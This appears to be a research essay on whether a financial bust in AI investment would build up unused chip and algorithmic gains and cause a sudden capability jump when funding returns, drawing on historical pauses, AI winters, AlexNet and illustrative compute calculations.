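DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity producing efficiency. American export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet its V3 model took only 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on better chips, and Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama's performance comparable or worse. They add that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The models also differed in their chips and in several methods, so the comparison doesn't show that scarcity caused the whole difference.

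DeepSeek's position also differed from that of a laboratory in a bust. Its chief executive said that "money has never been the problem", and blamed the bans on advanced chips. In a bust, chips would be cheap, but a laboratory would be short of money and might have to dismiss the researchers who would make better use of them. DeepSeek also worked while the rest of the industry was booming. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek itself had developed only 5 of the 17 catalogued innovations in V3. In a bust there would be fewer new methods to borrow. Josephson also notes that the most important methods in V3 work best at large scale, so even this economical model depended on a big training run.

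A shortage of chips would probably make research more efficient per chip, but there is little reason to think it would produce more total progress. If it did, laboratories could make faster progress by switching off some of their chips.

### AI systems as researchers

Much of the evidence so far comes from research that people did. AI systems now do some of the work, and they could replace some of the researchers who leave during a bust. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this in the project behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measures only programming, and a laboratory can write code much faster without making discoveries any faster if its researchers are waiting for experiments to finish.

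How much AI systems working as researchers would help depends on whether extra labour can make up for missing computation. In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model it can't, so even a million of them would add nothing. The version with labour uses an estimate that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and computation one-third. With λ at 0.95, as in the table, halving the computation for experiments would slow research by only about 20% at first, compared with 48% in the main version. If AI systems also increased research labour tenfold, research would initially go about 3.5 times as fast as before the cut.

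The second version is probably too generous at such extremes. It assumes that labour can always replace computation at the same rate, but at some point even a brilliant researcher has to train a model to see whether an idea works. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who says his colleagues try many ideas at small scale, carry the best ones to medium scale and test the survivors in larger experiments. He hopes automation will let them explore far more ideas. In a bust, AI researchers could greatly expand the first stage, but the last stage would still be expensive.

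AI systems that do research also need chips. Chips used to run them can't be used for experiments or to serve paying customers, and a laboratory short of cash needs those customers. With labour weighted at two-thirds, moving half the experimental chips to AI researchers would still speed up progress if it increased total research labour by more than about 41%. But if computation is what limits progress, the same move would nearly halve its rate.

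A bust is most likely to create a large algorithmic overhang, and so a sudden jump later, if AI researchers can find good methods on old hardware but need a much bigger training run to take advantage of them. If researchers can make large improvements with existing chips, laboratories will use those improvements straight away, and capability will keep rising without new investment. Few improvements will accumulate if researchers can do little without more chips.

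## What followed earlier pauses in AI and other technologies

Improvements that accumulate during a bust cause a jump in capability only if developers can use most of them soon after funding returns. History offers some evidence on whether they can, because wars and laws have interrupted other technologies, and AI has lost its funding before.

### The catch-up and resume models

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of a laboratory that stops making its training runs larger and later starts again. In the catch-up model, capability jumps to the level it would have reached without the pause. In the resume model, there is no jump. Progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves the laboratory three years behind for good. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but he doesn't know where.

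He asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of computation would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, a laboratory could catch up as soon as it had the chips. It would probably have been much weaker. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so four years of progress would be equivalent to about 81 times as much computation. In a bust, researchers would keep finding some of these improvements, but they would get no practice with larger training runs.

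That lost practice is one of Stein-Perlman's main reasons for doubting full catch-up. He argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the laboratory had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes some of what engineers have to learn. They have to split a very large model across many chips, and they often can't correct a mistake once training is over. After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found that a bug had left some benchmark test material in the training data, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

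AI progress also supports further progress, since better models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data. A laboratory that pauses loses some of these resources, so it is even less likely to catch up fully. In a bust, a laboratory could still earn money from its existing models and learn from how people use them, but it would have fewer investors and probably fewer staff.

Stein-Perlman wrote about legal caps on training and deliberately left out the case where a sudden increase in funding lets laboratories scale up. The omission matters because full catch-up is harder after a bust than after a cap. Spending would have kept growing without the bust, so investors would have to provide much more than the old budget to put AI back on its old path. If they restored only the old budget, laboratories would gain from better chips and methods but would still lack several years of growth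 in spending.

### Heninger's search for precedents

Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical analogues existed. Jeffrey Heninger looked for some in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his short answer was no.

He went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one of 21 case studies and the other of 135 entries that mostly track a technology's cost and production. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether a better input, such as a more powerful engine, had caused the rapid growth. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

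The land speed record was the closest match. It stopped rising in 1939, as the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not rise significantly again until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years, but progress stopped again before it quite reached the old trend.

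Progress in fibre-optic cables fits the pattern better, since it paused and then fully returned to the trend. But the pause happened because engineers needed three changes to work together before they could build the next generation of cable. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed whenever a design reached its limits and sped up when physicists invented a new one. These slowdowns had technical causes, so they are weak evidence of what happens when developers lose funding or permission.

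Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, came from outside the industry. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban, so he looked at consumption instead. People drank less after the ban than before, so he saw no sign of a large fall in costs. This is weak evidence, since people may drink less for many reasons besides price.

He also noted that people do not expect an overhang in nuclear power. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised the cost of new reactors. Supporters think looser rules could bring costs back down about tenfold, to their 1960s level, but they don't claim that costs would fall to the level they would have reached by now if the earlier decline had continued.

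Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause than catch up, though he still thought an overhang plausible enough to worry about. He gave three possible reasons: governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and researchers lose interest while it lasts, and suppliers improve an input more slowly after losing a major customer. The first doesn't apply to a bust, because investors can return without anyone repealing a law. The other two apply at least as strongly, since a bust is itself a loss of interest by investors. Heninger expected investors to come back faster than researchers who had moved to other careers.

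### Objections to the study

One reader suggested the US Navy as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of warships, but aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more in about four years. Heninger found that the available figures for naval tonnage were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. He also thought that the size of a navy depended mostly on the international situation. A country at war in the Pacific would have built many carriers even without the treaty.

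The same reader argued that an overhang does not require progress to return fully to its old trend. A pause reduces overall progress, but the first year after it can still bring more change than any single year would have brought without the pause. This is a better test for the bust argument, because that argument is about how abruptly capability rises. By this test, the land speed record is a precedent, even though it never returned to its old trend.

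The reader also pointed out that long pauses are very rare, which weakens Heninger's conclusion. Heninger showed that catch-up is rare among technologies in general, but most technologies never have a pause imposed from outside, so his finding doesn't show how often catch-up follows such a pause. His main examples are too few to estimate this. Land speed partly caught up, the data on alcohol are poor, and nuclear power still faces the rules that interrupted it.

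Another reader said AI's own history includes overhangs, because researchers have often beaten the best existing results soon after new hardware let them try bigger or slower methods.

### The AI winters

Popular histories describe two "AI winters", periods when AI lost much of its funding. The first began in the mid-1970s and the second in the late 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

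Some funders withdrew from AI in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for a British research council that wanted to justify ending its support for the country's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. That year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the defence agency that paid for much of American AI, from funding research without a direct military use. But membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts may have hurt a few famous laboratories, but interest in AI kept spreading elsewhere. Membership doesn't measure research budgets, but its near-tripling makes the 1970s a poor example of a pause in AI.

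AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s. Companies and governments had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many buyers then found they had to hire new experts to maintain the programs. The computer maker DEC said that two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, which few companies could afford. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups, and at the end of 1987 DARPA, formerly ARPA, abandoned its main project to build a self-driving military vehicle.

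Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Research continued throughout, although grants became harder to get. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. Some researchers and companies continued their work under other names, such as "machine learning" or "business logic".

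Speech recognition, which depended on cheaper computers, improved gradually through this period. By 1984 IBM had a statistical system that could reliably transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy software that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer. Developers used faster machines as they became available, so no large reserve of unused computing power built up that could have caused a sudden jump.

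Expert systems never returned to their earlier trend. The most ambitious project of that boom, Cyc, set out to encode everyday knowledge as rules and received more than $500 million. It continued through the AI winter and has grown to 30 million rules, but even with decades of cheaper computing it did not become the general reasoner its founder had imagined. When investors returned to AI in the 2010s, they funded neural networks instead. The catch-up and resume models both assume that the same technology starts again after a pause.

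### Neural networks and gaming chips

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. In 1986 researchers published an influential paper on how to train networks with several layers. Bell Labs' networks were reading cheques commercially by 1996, but neural networks remained outside the mainstream for about another 15 years, partly because they needed so much data and computation.

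The computation came from hardware that other customers had paid for. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that replaced expert systems gave neural-network researchers enough power for networks with many layers. Graphics chips, which companies sold mainly for video games, came next. They suit neural networks well because they do many simple calculations at once.

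In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition to recognise what is in a picture. They had trained it on just two gaming graphics cards, and it easily beat every other entry, including programs that specialists had refined for years. Hinton had achieved a similar result in speech recognition in 2009, when he and two graduate students took a few months to match a system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade.

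This is the best example in AI's history of an overhang being released. The chips were cheap, the basic training method was 26 years old, and performance rose sharply when researchers combined them with enough data.

The release was slower than the story of AlexNet suggests. Sevilla and colleagues trace the idea of using graphics chips for machine learning back to 2005. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on these chips by 2006 and a network with 100 million parameters by 2009. Other neural networks set records for recognising handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet came about seven years after the first proposals. Similarly, a jet car first set the land speed record five years after jet engines became easily available.

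The delay fits Shulman and Sandberg's idea of a missing insight better than it fits a shortage of funds. A university group could easily afford two gaming cards, but most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks decades earlier, and the few who persisted still had to improve their methods and find enough training data.

### Training computation before and after 2010

Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much computation went into training each of 123 notable AI systems from 1952 to 2022.

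| Period | Systems | Doubling time of training computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| 2010–2022 | All but the unusually large | 5.7 months | 4–9 months |
| Late 2015–2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months | 8–17 months |

The data show no clear sign that training runs fell below their earlier trend during the AI winter and later climbed back, as they should have if the winter had stopped their growth. Before 2010, training computation grew roughly in line with Moore's law, which is what one would expect if researchers had steady budgets and bought better computers as they came out. That trend rests on only 19 systems, so it could hide a dip of a few years. Still, there is no clear case in AI's history in which a winter stopped the largest training runs from growing for years and they then caught up.

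Growth in training computation sped up around 2010, but without a sudden break. How long the catch-up took depends on the size of the reserve of unused computing power, which nobody has measured. If the old and new trends are both extended from 2010, training computation reached ten times the old trend after about two years and a hundred times after a little over four. So if gaming chips had put a hundredfold increase within reach by 2010, researchers would have needed until about 2014 to use it all, or until early 2012 for a tenfold increase.

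Training computation kept doubling about every six months until 2022. Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so bigger budgets must explain much of the later growth. If developers had only been drawing on a reserve, growth should have returned to the old rate once the reserve ran out.

Sevilla and colleagues found a sudden break in late 2015, when large companies began to train systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo with roughly a hundred times as much computation as other systems then used. They think a sharp rise in funding explains it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version, cost an estimated $35 million. They are not confident that the largest models form a separate group, but they also saw a break when they looked only at models that set new records for computation.

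The break of 2015 may be a better guide than AlexNet to the end of a bust, because rich companies suddenly spent far more on training. It included the jump in Go ability that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed. But Go had been a neglected field, and a Go program has little effect on the economy.

The next few years look more like the resume model. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used only about 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. An earlier OpenAI analysis found that training computation doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but the largest models did not return to that pace after the lull. This is weak evidence against catch-up, because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually expensive project that made the earlier trend look steeper. Companies may also have slowed down because of rising costs and, from 2020, a chip shortage.

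### How far these cases apply to a bust now

Gamers paid for the chips that trained AlexNet, and military and airline customers paid for the jet engines later used in cars that set land speed records. AI researchers and the builders of those cars were such a small part of the market that chips and engines kept improving without their business. Chip progress now depends much more on AI companies, so a bust would slow it.

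Catch-up could still be faster than after 2010. The researchers who revived neural networks had to learn to use graphics chips and persuade others that the approach worked. After a modern bust, many engineers would already know how to train very large models.

A long bust could scatter this expertise, though. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that past AI busts affected the funding and direction of research as well as commercial investment. If customers abandoned language models because they were not worth the price, researchers might move to a different approach, as they did after expert systems. Better chips would probably help with the new approach too, but many improvements made specifically for language models might not.

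The largest difference is the size of the budgets. After 2012, developers could increase spending so much because they had started small. A thousandfold increase takes a $10,000 project to $10 million, which a large company can easily afford, but it would take a $1 billion training run to $1 trillion, more than Moody's expects the five giants and CoreWeave to invest in total in 2026. After a bust, investors might restore the old budget or even multiply it several times, but they could not repeat the increase that followed AlexNet. A jump of that size would have to come mostly from better chips and algorithms.

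## How large and how sudden the jump on resumption could be

This example uses only illustrative numbers to show roughly how large a jump could be if it came mostly from chips and algorithms.

### A four-year bust in numbers

Suppose that before the bust a developer triples spending on its largest training run every year. Each year, chips also give 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.3 × 3 = 11.7-fold a year, or 1.07 orders of magnitude.

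The spending figure is close to recent growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's total spending on computing has tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled. The figure for chips is below the 49% a year that Epoch measured from 2023 to 2025, but it matches the long-run rate of about 30% in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

After a four-year bust, the developer gets its old budget back and trains the largest model it can afford. The jump is the effective compute of that training run divided by that of the largest run before it.

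In Case A, nobody trains frontier models during the bust, but chips and algorithms improve as fast as before. After four years, a dollar buys 1.3⁴ = 2.86 times as much computation, and algorithms are 3⁴ = 81 times as efficient. When training resumes, effective compute jumps by a factor of 2.86 × 81 = 231, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Before the bust, that much progress took about 2.2 years, so AI is still 1.8 years behind schedule after the jump. Without the bust, effective compute would have grown about 18,700-fold, which is 81 times as much, because spending would also have tripled in each of the four years.

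Even without a bust, spending might not have kept tripling. Epoch argues that the leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the industry for only a few more years. After that, their computing could keep growing fourfold a year only if total capital expenditure more than doubled annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The loss from a bust would therefore probably be smaller than 81-fold.

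In Case B, the developer keeps training on a third of its old budget. Its first run in the bust is smaller than its last one in the boom, but chips and algorithms together improve 3.9-fold a year, so it passes its old record after about ten months. By the end of the bust, effective compute is 231 / 3 = 77 times that of the last boom run. Restoring the budget adds only a factor of three, which is what the developer added every year during the boom.

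In Case C, both trends slow down, as they probably would in a real bust. Chips improve 1.15-fold a year and algorithms 1.3-fold, so the total gain after four years is only fivefold. If training had stopped, the whole gain would come as a jump when it resumed. If training had continued on a third of the budget, effective compute would rise 1.7-fold during the bust and another threefold when the full budget returned.

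| Case | Gain during the bust | Jump when the old budget returns | Share of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap that the jump covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: training stops, trends continue | none | 231× | 59% |
| B: training continues on a third, trends continue | 77× | 3× | 12% |
| C: training stops, trends slow | none | 5× | 17% |
| C: training continues on a third, trends slow | 1.7× | 3× | 12% |

The last column is in orders of magnitude. AI is equally capable at the end of Cases A and B, which differ only in how much of the improvement people see along the way.

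The 231-fold jump is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, because algorithms are unlikely to keep tripling in efficiency each year in an industry that cannot afford a single frontier run. It is more plausible to assume a steady research budget, though this still requires laboratories to keep paying for research while they stop training frontier models. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, with the same guess as before about how quickly ideas become harder to find, algorithms would then improve about 8.5-fold over the four years. Combined with a 2.86-fold improvement in chips, this would give a jump of about 24-fold, which covers 35% of Davidson's gap.

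### Who would leave the gains unused?

Two formulas cover all of these cases. Let h be the yearly improvement in chips, a the yearly improvement in algorithms, T the length of the bust in years and s the share of the old budget that the developer keeps spending on training. Then

jump if training stops = (h × a)^T

jump if training continues = 1/s

The second formula does not include chips or algorithms, so a developer that kept training on a third of its budget gets a threefold jump whether algorithms improved 81-fold or not at all. Better chips and algorithms cause a jump only if nobody uses them as they arrive.

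That condition is hardest to meet when the gains are large. If the largest training run of the boom cost $1 billion, a developer could match it at Case A's rates for $256 million after one year, $66 million after two, $17 million after three and $4.3 million after four. Many start-ups could raise $4.3 million, and one that spent $43 million could train a model with ten times the effective compute of the boom's best. In Case C, matching the old record would still cost $200 million after four years, so it is easier to believe that nobody would try, but the unused gain would be only fivefold.

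Small developers may gain less, because some algorithms work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers who kept scaling up at the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' gains from algorithms were much closer to the gains from better hardware. The start-up with $4.3 million might get only a fraction of the 81-fold improvement, and the rest would not come until someone with a large budget used the algorithms.

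The same effect could make the jump in Case B larger than threefold. According to the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their experiments, tripling a transformer's computation is equivalent to multiplying an LSTM's by about 4.6. If researchers found an equally large improvement on the transformer during the bust, restoring the budget would be equivalent to about a 4.6-fold increase in computation with the old method, far less than 231-fold.

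A ban on frontier training would leave far more of the gains unused than a bust would, because it would stop even the rich developers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related case, in which a laboratory stops advancing its models for a year and puts all its computing into safety research while that computing grows fourfold. Afterwards it can follow its original path, a year late, by using one-eighth of its computing for research instead of half. If it went back to using half, it would have four times as much research computing at that stage as on the original path, and could go faster. In a financial bust, a laboratory's computing would grow slowly or shrink, so it would have no such surplus.

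Some legal limits would allow most of the gains. If a law capped the number of operations in a training run, developers could still apply better algorithms to runs of the permitted size. In Case A, algorithms supply about four-fifths of the jump, measured in orders of magnitude. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also concludes that unused software efficiency is the largest overhang and the one that developers use up fastest.

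A bust would not constrain rich companies or governments in that way, and if even one of them trained models with a third of the old budget, Case A would become Case B.

### How much of the takeoff a jump could cover

Even after the 231-fold jump, closing Davidson's gap would require a further 43-fold increase, which would take about a year and a half at the boom's rate of growth.

Davidson thought gaps from tenfold to 100-million-fold were plausible, though he found gaps below about 100-fold hard to reconcile with how AI had improved as training runs grew. If the gap is 100-fold, Case A's jump would cover all of it, and Case C's fivefold jump would cover about a third on a log scale. If the gap is 100-million-fold, Case A's jump would cover only 30% on the same scale.

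All these shares assume that the bust begins at the start of the gap, when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. That timing is the most favourable for a dangerous jump, but it is unlikely. Davidson estimated that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable. Customers would very likely pay for such a product. A banking crisis might still interrupt investment, but investors would have a strong reason to return soon, and a short bust leaves time for only a small jump. At Case A's rates, a one-year bust would lead to a 3.9-fold jump.

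A long bust is more likely to begin earlier, while AI is still disappointing. If AI were a factor of ten short of the 20% level when the bust began, Case A's jump would close about a third of the gap.

### How quickly money becomes a larger model

This section has so far assumed that the old budget returns all at once, but a developer needs time to turn money into computing power. Epoch AI estimates how long different kinds of expansion take, depending on how much a developer wants to invest in computing.

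| What the laboratory needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

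Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year, though it accepts the effect could be smaller.

The cost of a training run includes the cost of chips only for the time the run uses them. If a run takes nine months and chips last four years, a developer would have to buy about $5.3 billion worth of chips for a $1 billion run, unless it rented them. By Epoch's table, that would normally mean building a data centre and waiting one to three years.

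Returning to an earlier level of spending should be faster than building from nothing, because buildings and power connections outlast chips, so developers could put new chips in old data centres. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks. Abandoned, half-finished buildings could help too. In its construction data, Epoch AI assumes about 150 days from a finished roof to a working data centre if cooling and power are ready.

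Then the developer has to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months. With six months to obtain chips, up to three to install them and up to nine to train, a new frontier model might appear 18 months after the money returned. It would take longer if chipmakers had cut production, because the equipment for upgrading a factory takes 12 to 18 months to deliver and memory could be scarce for about two years.

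Progress becomes gradual when chips arrive in batches and developers train a new model on each batch. A delay alone does not necessarily make the jump more gradual. If all the chips arrived on the same day, 18 months after investors came back, the jump would happen 18 months later and would be somewhat larger because algorithms would have kept improving.

Suppose spending climbs back to its old level over R years. Chips and algorithms improve at their old rates during the recovery, and J is the jump that would have happened if the whole budget had returned at once. Effective compute then grows faster than it did in the boom only if

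R < log J / log 3

The 3 is the factor by which spending grew each year during the boom, and the gains stored up in the bust have to make up for that missing growth. Progress is faster than in the boom if the recovery takes less than about five years in Case A, 2.9 years for the 24-fold jump, or a year and a half for Case C's fivefold jump.

With a two-year recovery, effective compute grows about 59-fold a year in Case A, 19-fold with the 24-fold jump, and 8.7-fold in Case C, compared with 11.7-fold in the boom. A recovery of ordinary length would therefore remove the jump in Case C but not in Case A, where progress would be far faster than at any time in the boom.

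### Investors who have lost money

Investors may also choose to return slowly. Epoch argues that even in a boom, investors prefer to fund a large expansion in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see the returns from each stage before funding the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

After a bust, investors might pay for a $10 million training run, then a $100 million run, and finally a $1 billion run, as in the boom. In Case A, the first of these models would have 2.3 times the effective compute of the boom's best model, the second 23 times and the third 231 times. If each stage took a year, progress would still be faster than in the boom, but people would see two increasingly capable models before the last one arrived.

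Early success might also make investors less cautious. If a $10 million model beat every model from the boom, investors would have a strong reason to fund a $1 billion one, and they might do so in less than a year.

The boom provides some evidence that large sums can be raised quickly. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt for the plan (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

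But most of that money depended on backing from richer companies. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy AI hardware for Anthropic, and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest group of protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion. Lenders without Broadcom's protection, who would also be repaid last, wanted 8.5%. At that rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year. Google gave similar support for the data centres that would house the hardware.

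A bust could damage this system in several ways. Broadcom and Google might be less willing to offer guarantees after paying out on some. Lenders, who treat the hardware as collateral, would have seen how far prices for used AI hardware fall in a glut. Epoch expects later deals to become easier as the early ones build up a record of payments, but in a bust that record would include defaults.

Lenders are releasing the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the hardware arrives. If willing lenders did the same after a bust, a laboratory would receive its chips in batches and could start training before it had them all.

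### Lost staff and lost practice

Losing staff and practice in the bust would make a very large training run riskier for a laboratory. AI Impacts leaves open how efficiently developers could turn extra money into a more capable model in a run much larger than any before it.

Practice runs need not take long. On the same chips, a run one-tenth as large takes one-tenth of the time, so before a nine-month run, a laboratory could complete one a tenth the size in about 27 days and one a hundredth the size in under three. Together, they would add about a month of computing.

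A failed training run would delay a laboratory much longer if nobody who had solved a similar problem still worked there. Engineers can look for faults in smaller runs first, but some appear only at full scale. A laboratory that kept its staff through the bust would have a large advantage over one that had to hire again.

Chipmakers and builders would have the same problem. Epoch's lead times don't include the time needed to train workers for a large expansion of chip production, so they could be too short if workers had left the industry during a bust.

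### Chips that developers could redirect at once

Lead times matter much less if the chips are already running somewhere else. Epoch estimates that the five leading laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30%. Computing outside the five laboratories served smaller developers, cloud customers and systems that recommend advertisements or videos.

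OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, so a laboratory that ran short of money could give up chips and rent them again once funding returned. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic had access to perhaps a million or more at the end of 2025, so renting Colossus 1 increased its computing by up to 30% without any new construction. That is a large increase, but a jump of one or two orders of magnitude would take far more.

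A laboratory can also redirect its own chips to the final training run. Denain and Wu point out that this run follows a long and expensive process of experiments, data generation and unreleased models. If the final run uses a tenth of a laboratory's research computing, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, the laboratory could make it five times as large by giving it half of that computing. It could do this today without a bust. The only difference after a bust is that researchers might have more untested methods that justified taking computing from other research.

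Davidson's model includes a similar effect for the whole world. Total spending on chips doubles only about every three years, but once people recognise what AI is worth, the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. The takeoffs of less than a year in his simulations come mostly from a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise this share. He estimated in 2023 that developers could still raise it by three or four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 they would have room for only one or two. If frontier training stopped in a bust while chips kept serving customers, developers would regain much of that room.

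But the chips would be getting old. Transformer reports that the investor Harris Kupperman first estimated that AI companies would need $160 billion of revenue a year, for at least a decade, to break even on 2025's capital expenditure. He raised this to $320 billion or more because AI data centres become obsolete so quickly. In the earlier example, the company that cut its chip purchases by 80% still had 101% of its original fleet after two years, but only 43% after four.

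A developer would therefore have the most chips to redirect at once after a short bust, when there are few unused improvements to apply. At Case A's rates, a two-year bust gives a 15-fold jump. The developer could achieve much of that quickly with its old chips, because better algorithms supply a factor of nine and need no new chips. After four years the possible jump is 231-fold, but the developer would have to buy most of the chips for it.

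### If spending overshoots its old level

Investors might also come back with more money than before, and a budget ten times as large makes the jump ten times as large. The table shows the resulting jumps. It also shows how much a single run would have to cost to cross all of Davidson's gap, assuming the largest run of the boom cost $1 billion.

| Case | Jump with ten times the old budget | Cost of a run that crosses the 10,000-fold gap |
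|---|---|---|
| A: training stops, trends continue | 2,310× | $43 billion |
| Training stops, steady research budget | 240× | $410 billion |
| C: training stops, trends slow | 50× | $2 trillion |
| B or C: training continues on a third | 30× | $3.3 trillion |

Only the first of these runs looks affordable, and even that one would need about $230 billion worth of chips, assuming the chips last four years and the run takes nine months. Epoch's table lists a need for around $300 billion of new chip factories, with a wait of four to five years. Factories left partly empty after the bust would shorten the wait, and so would better chips, because the run would need fewer of them.

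The need to build new data centres would be a second constraint, since the halls left over from the boom could hold only a limited number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Local opposition can also stop a site from being built. The town of Lordstown, where OpenAI already has a project, has banned future data centres.

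A determined government or company could beat these times. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Epoch thinks an "AI Manhattan Project" with massive upfront spending might shorten lead times further, but notes that there is little evidence on how much extra money would help.

An overshoot would probably follow the first post-bust model, because investors who had recently lost money would want to see something impressive before they spent more than ever. In Case A, there would be a 231-fold jump on the old budget, then a further tenfold or more as new chips and data centres became available over the next few years. The two increases would come in very quick succession, but the first model would be on sale while the second was still being built. In Case C, a fivefold improvement would be less than a year of progress at the boom's pace, and it might not persuade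 anyone to overshoot.

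## How much of the case for slow takeoff survives

A bust would undermine only some of Christiano's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. He listed a few of his reasons in what is evidently a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on economic output until just before it became transformative.

His reply starts from a simple model in which AI and people are perfect substitutes, so world output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. Over four years, AI output rises from about 1 unit to 100, and total output rises from 101 to 200. In the fifth year, AI output reaches 300 and the total doubles to 400. With ordinary growth in human output included, the total slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so this takeoff narrowly counts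 as slow. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, takeoff would be fast.

Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that, at a time when AI revenue was still in the billions. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, though nearly all of it was for cases close to the boundary. But he also expected three things to slow AI down:

- People and AI complement each other, so together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. One reader replied that complementarity was low enough to ignore, but would have found slow takeoff likely otherwise.
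- Computers and large experiments take time and money to provide, so doubling the supply of researchers doesn't double the rate of progress.
- AI was growing quickly partly because investment was. Once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, they would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets so fast.

A bust wouldn't affect complementarity, and developers would still need chips and data centres afterwards. But it would undermine the point about investment. Christiano expected spending growth to have slowed by the time anyone built transformative AI, whereas in a recovery spending could be growing very fast again at that stage.

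### Products that stay in use

A defender of slow takeoff can reply that a bust would not take away the AI people already use. OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026). Anthropic's revenue then tripled in one quarter of 2026. Many of these companies' customers would keep paying even if nobody trained a better model for years, and voters and officials would keep encountering AI at work. When training resumed and new models arrived, people would already know roughly what AI was.

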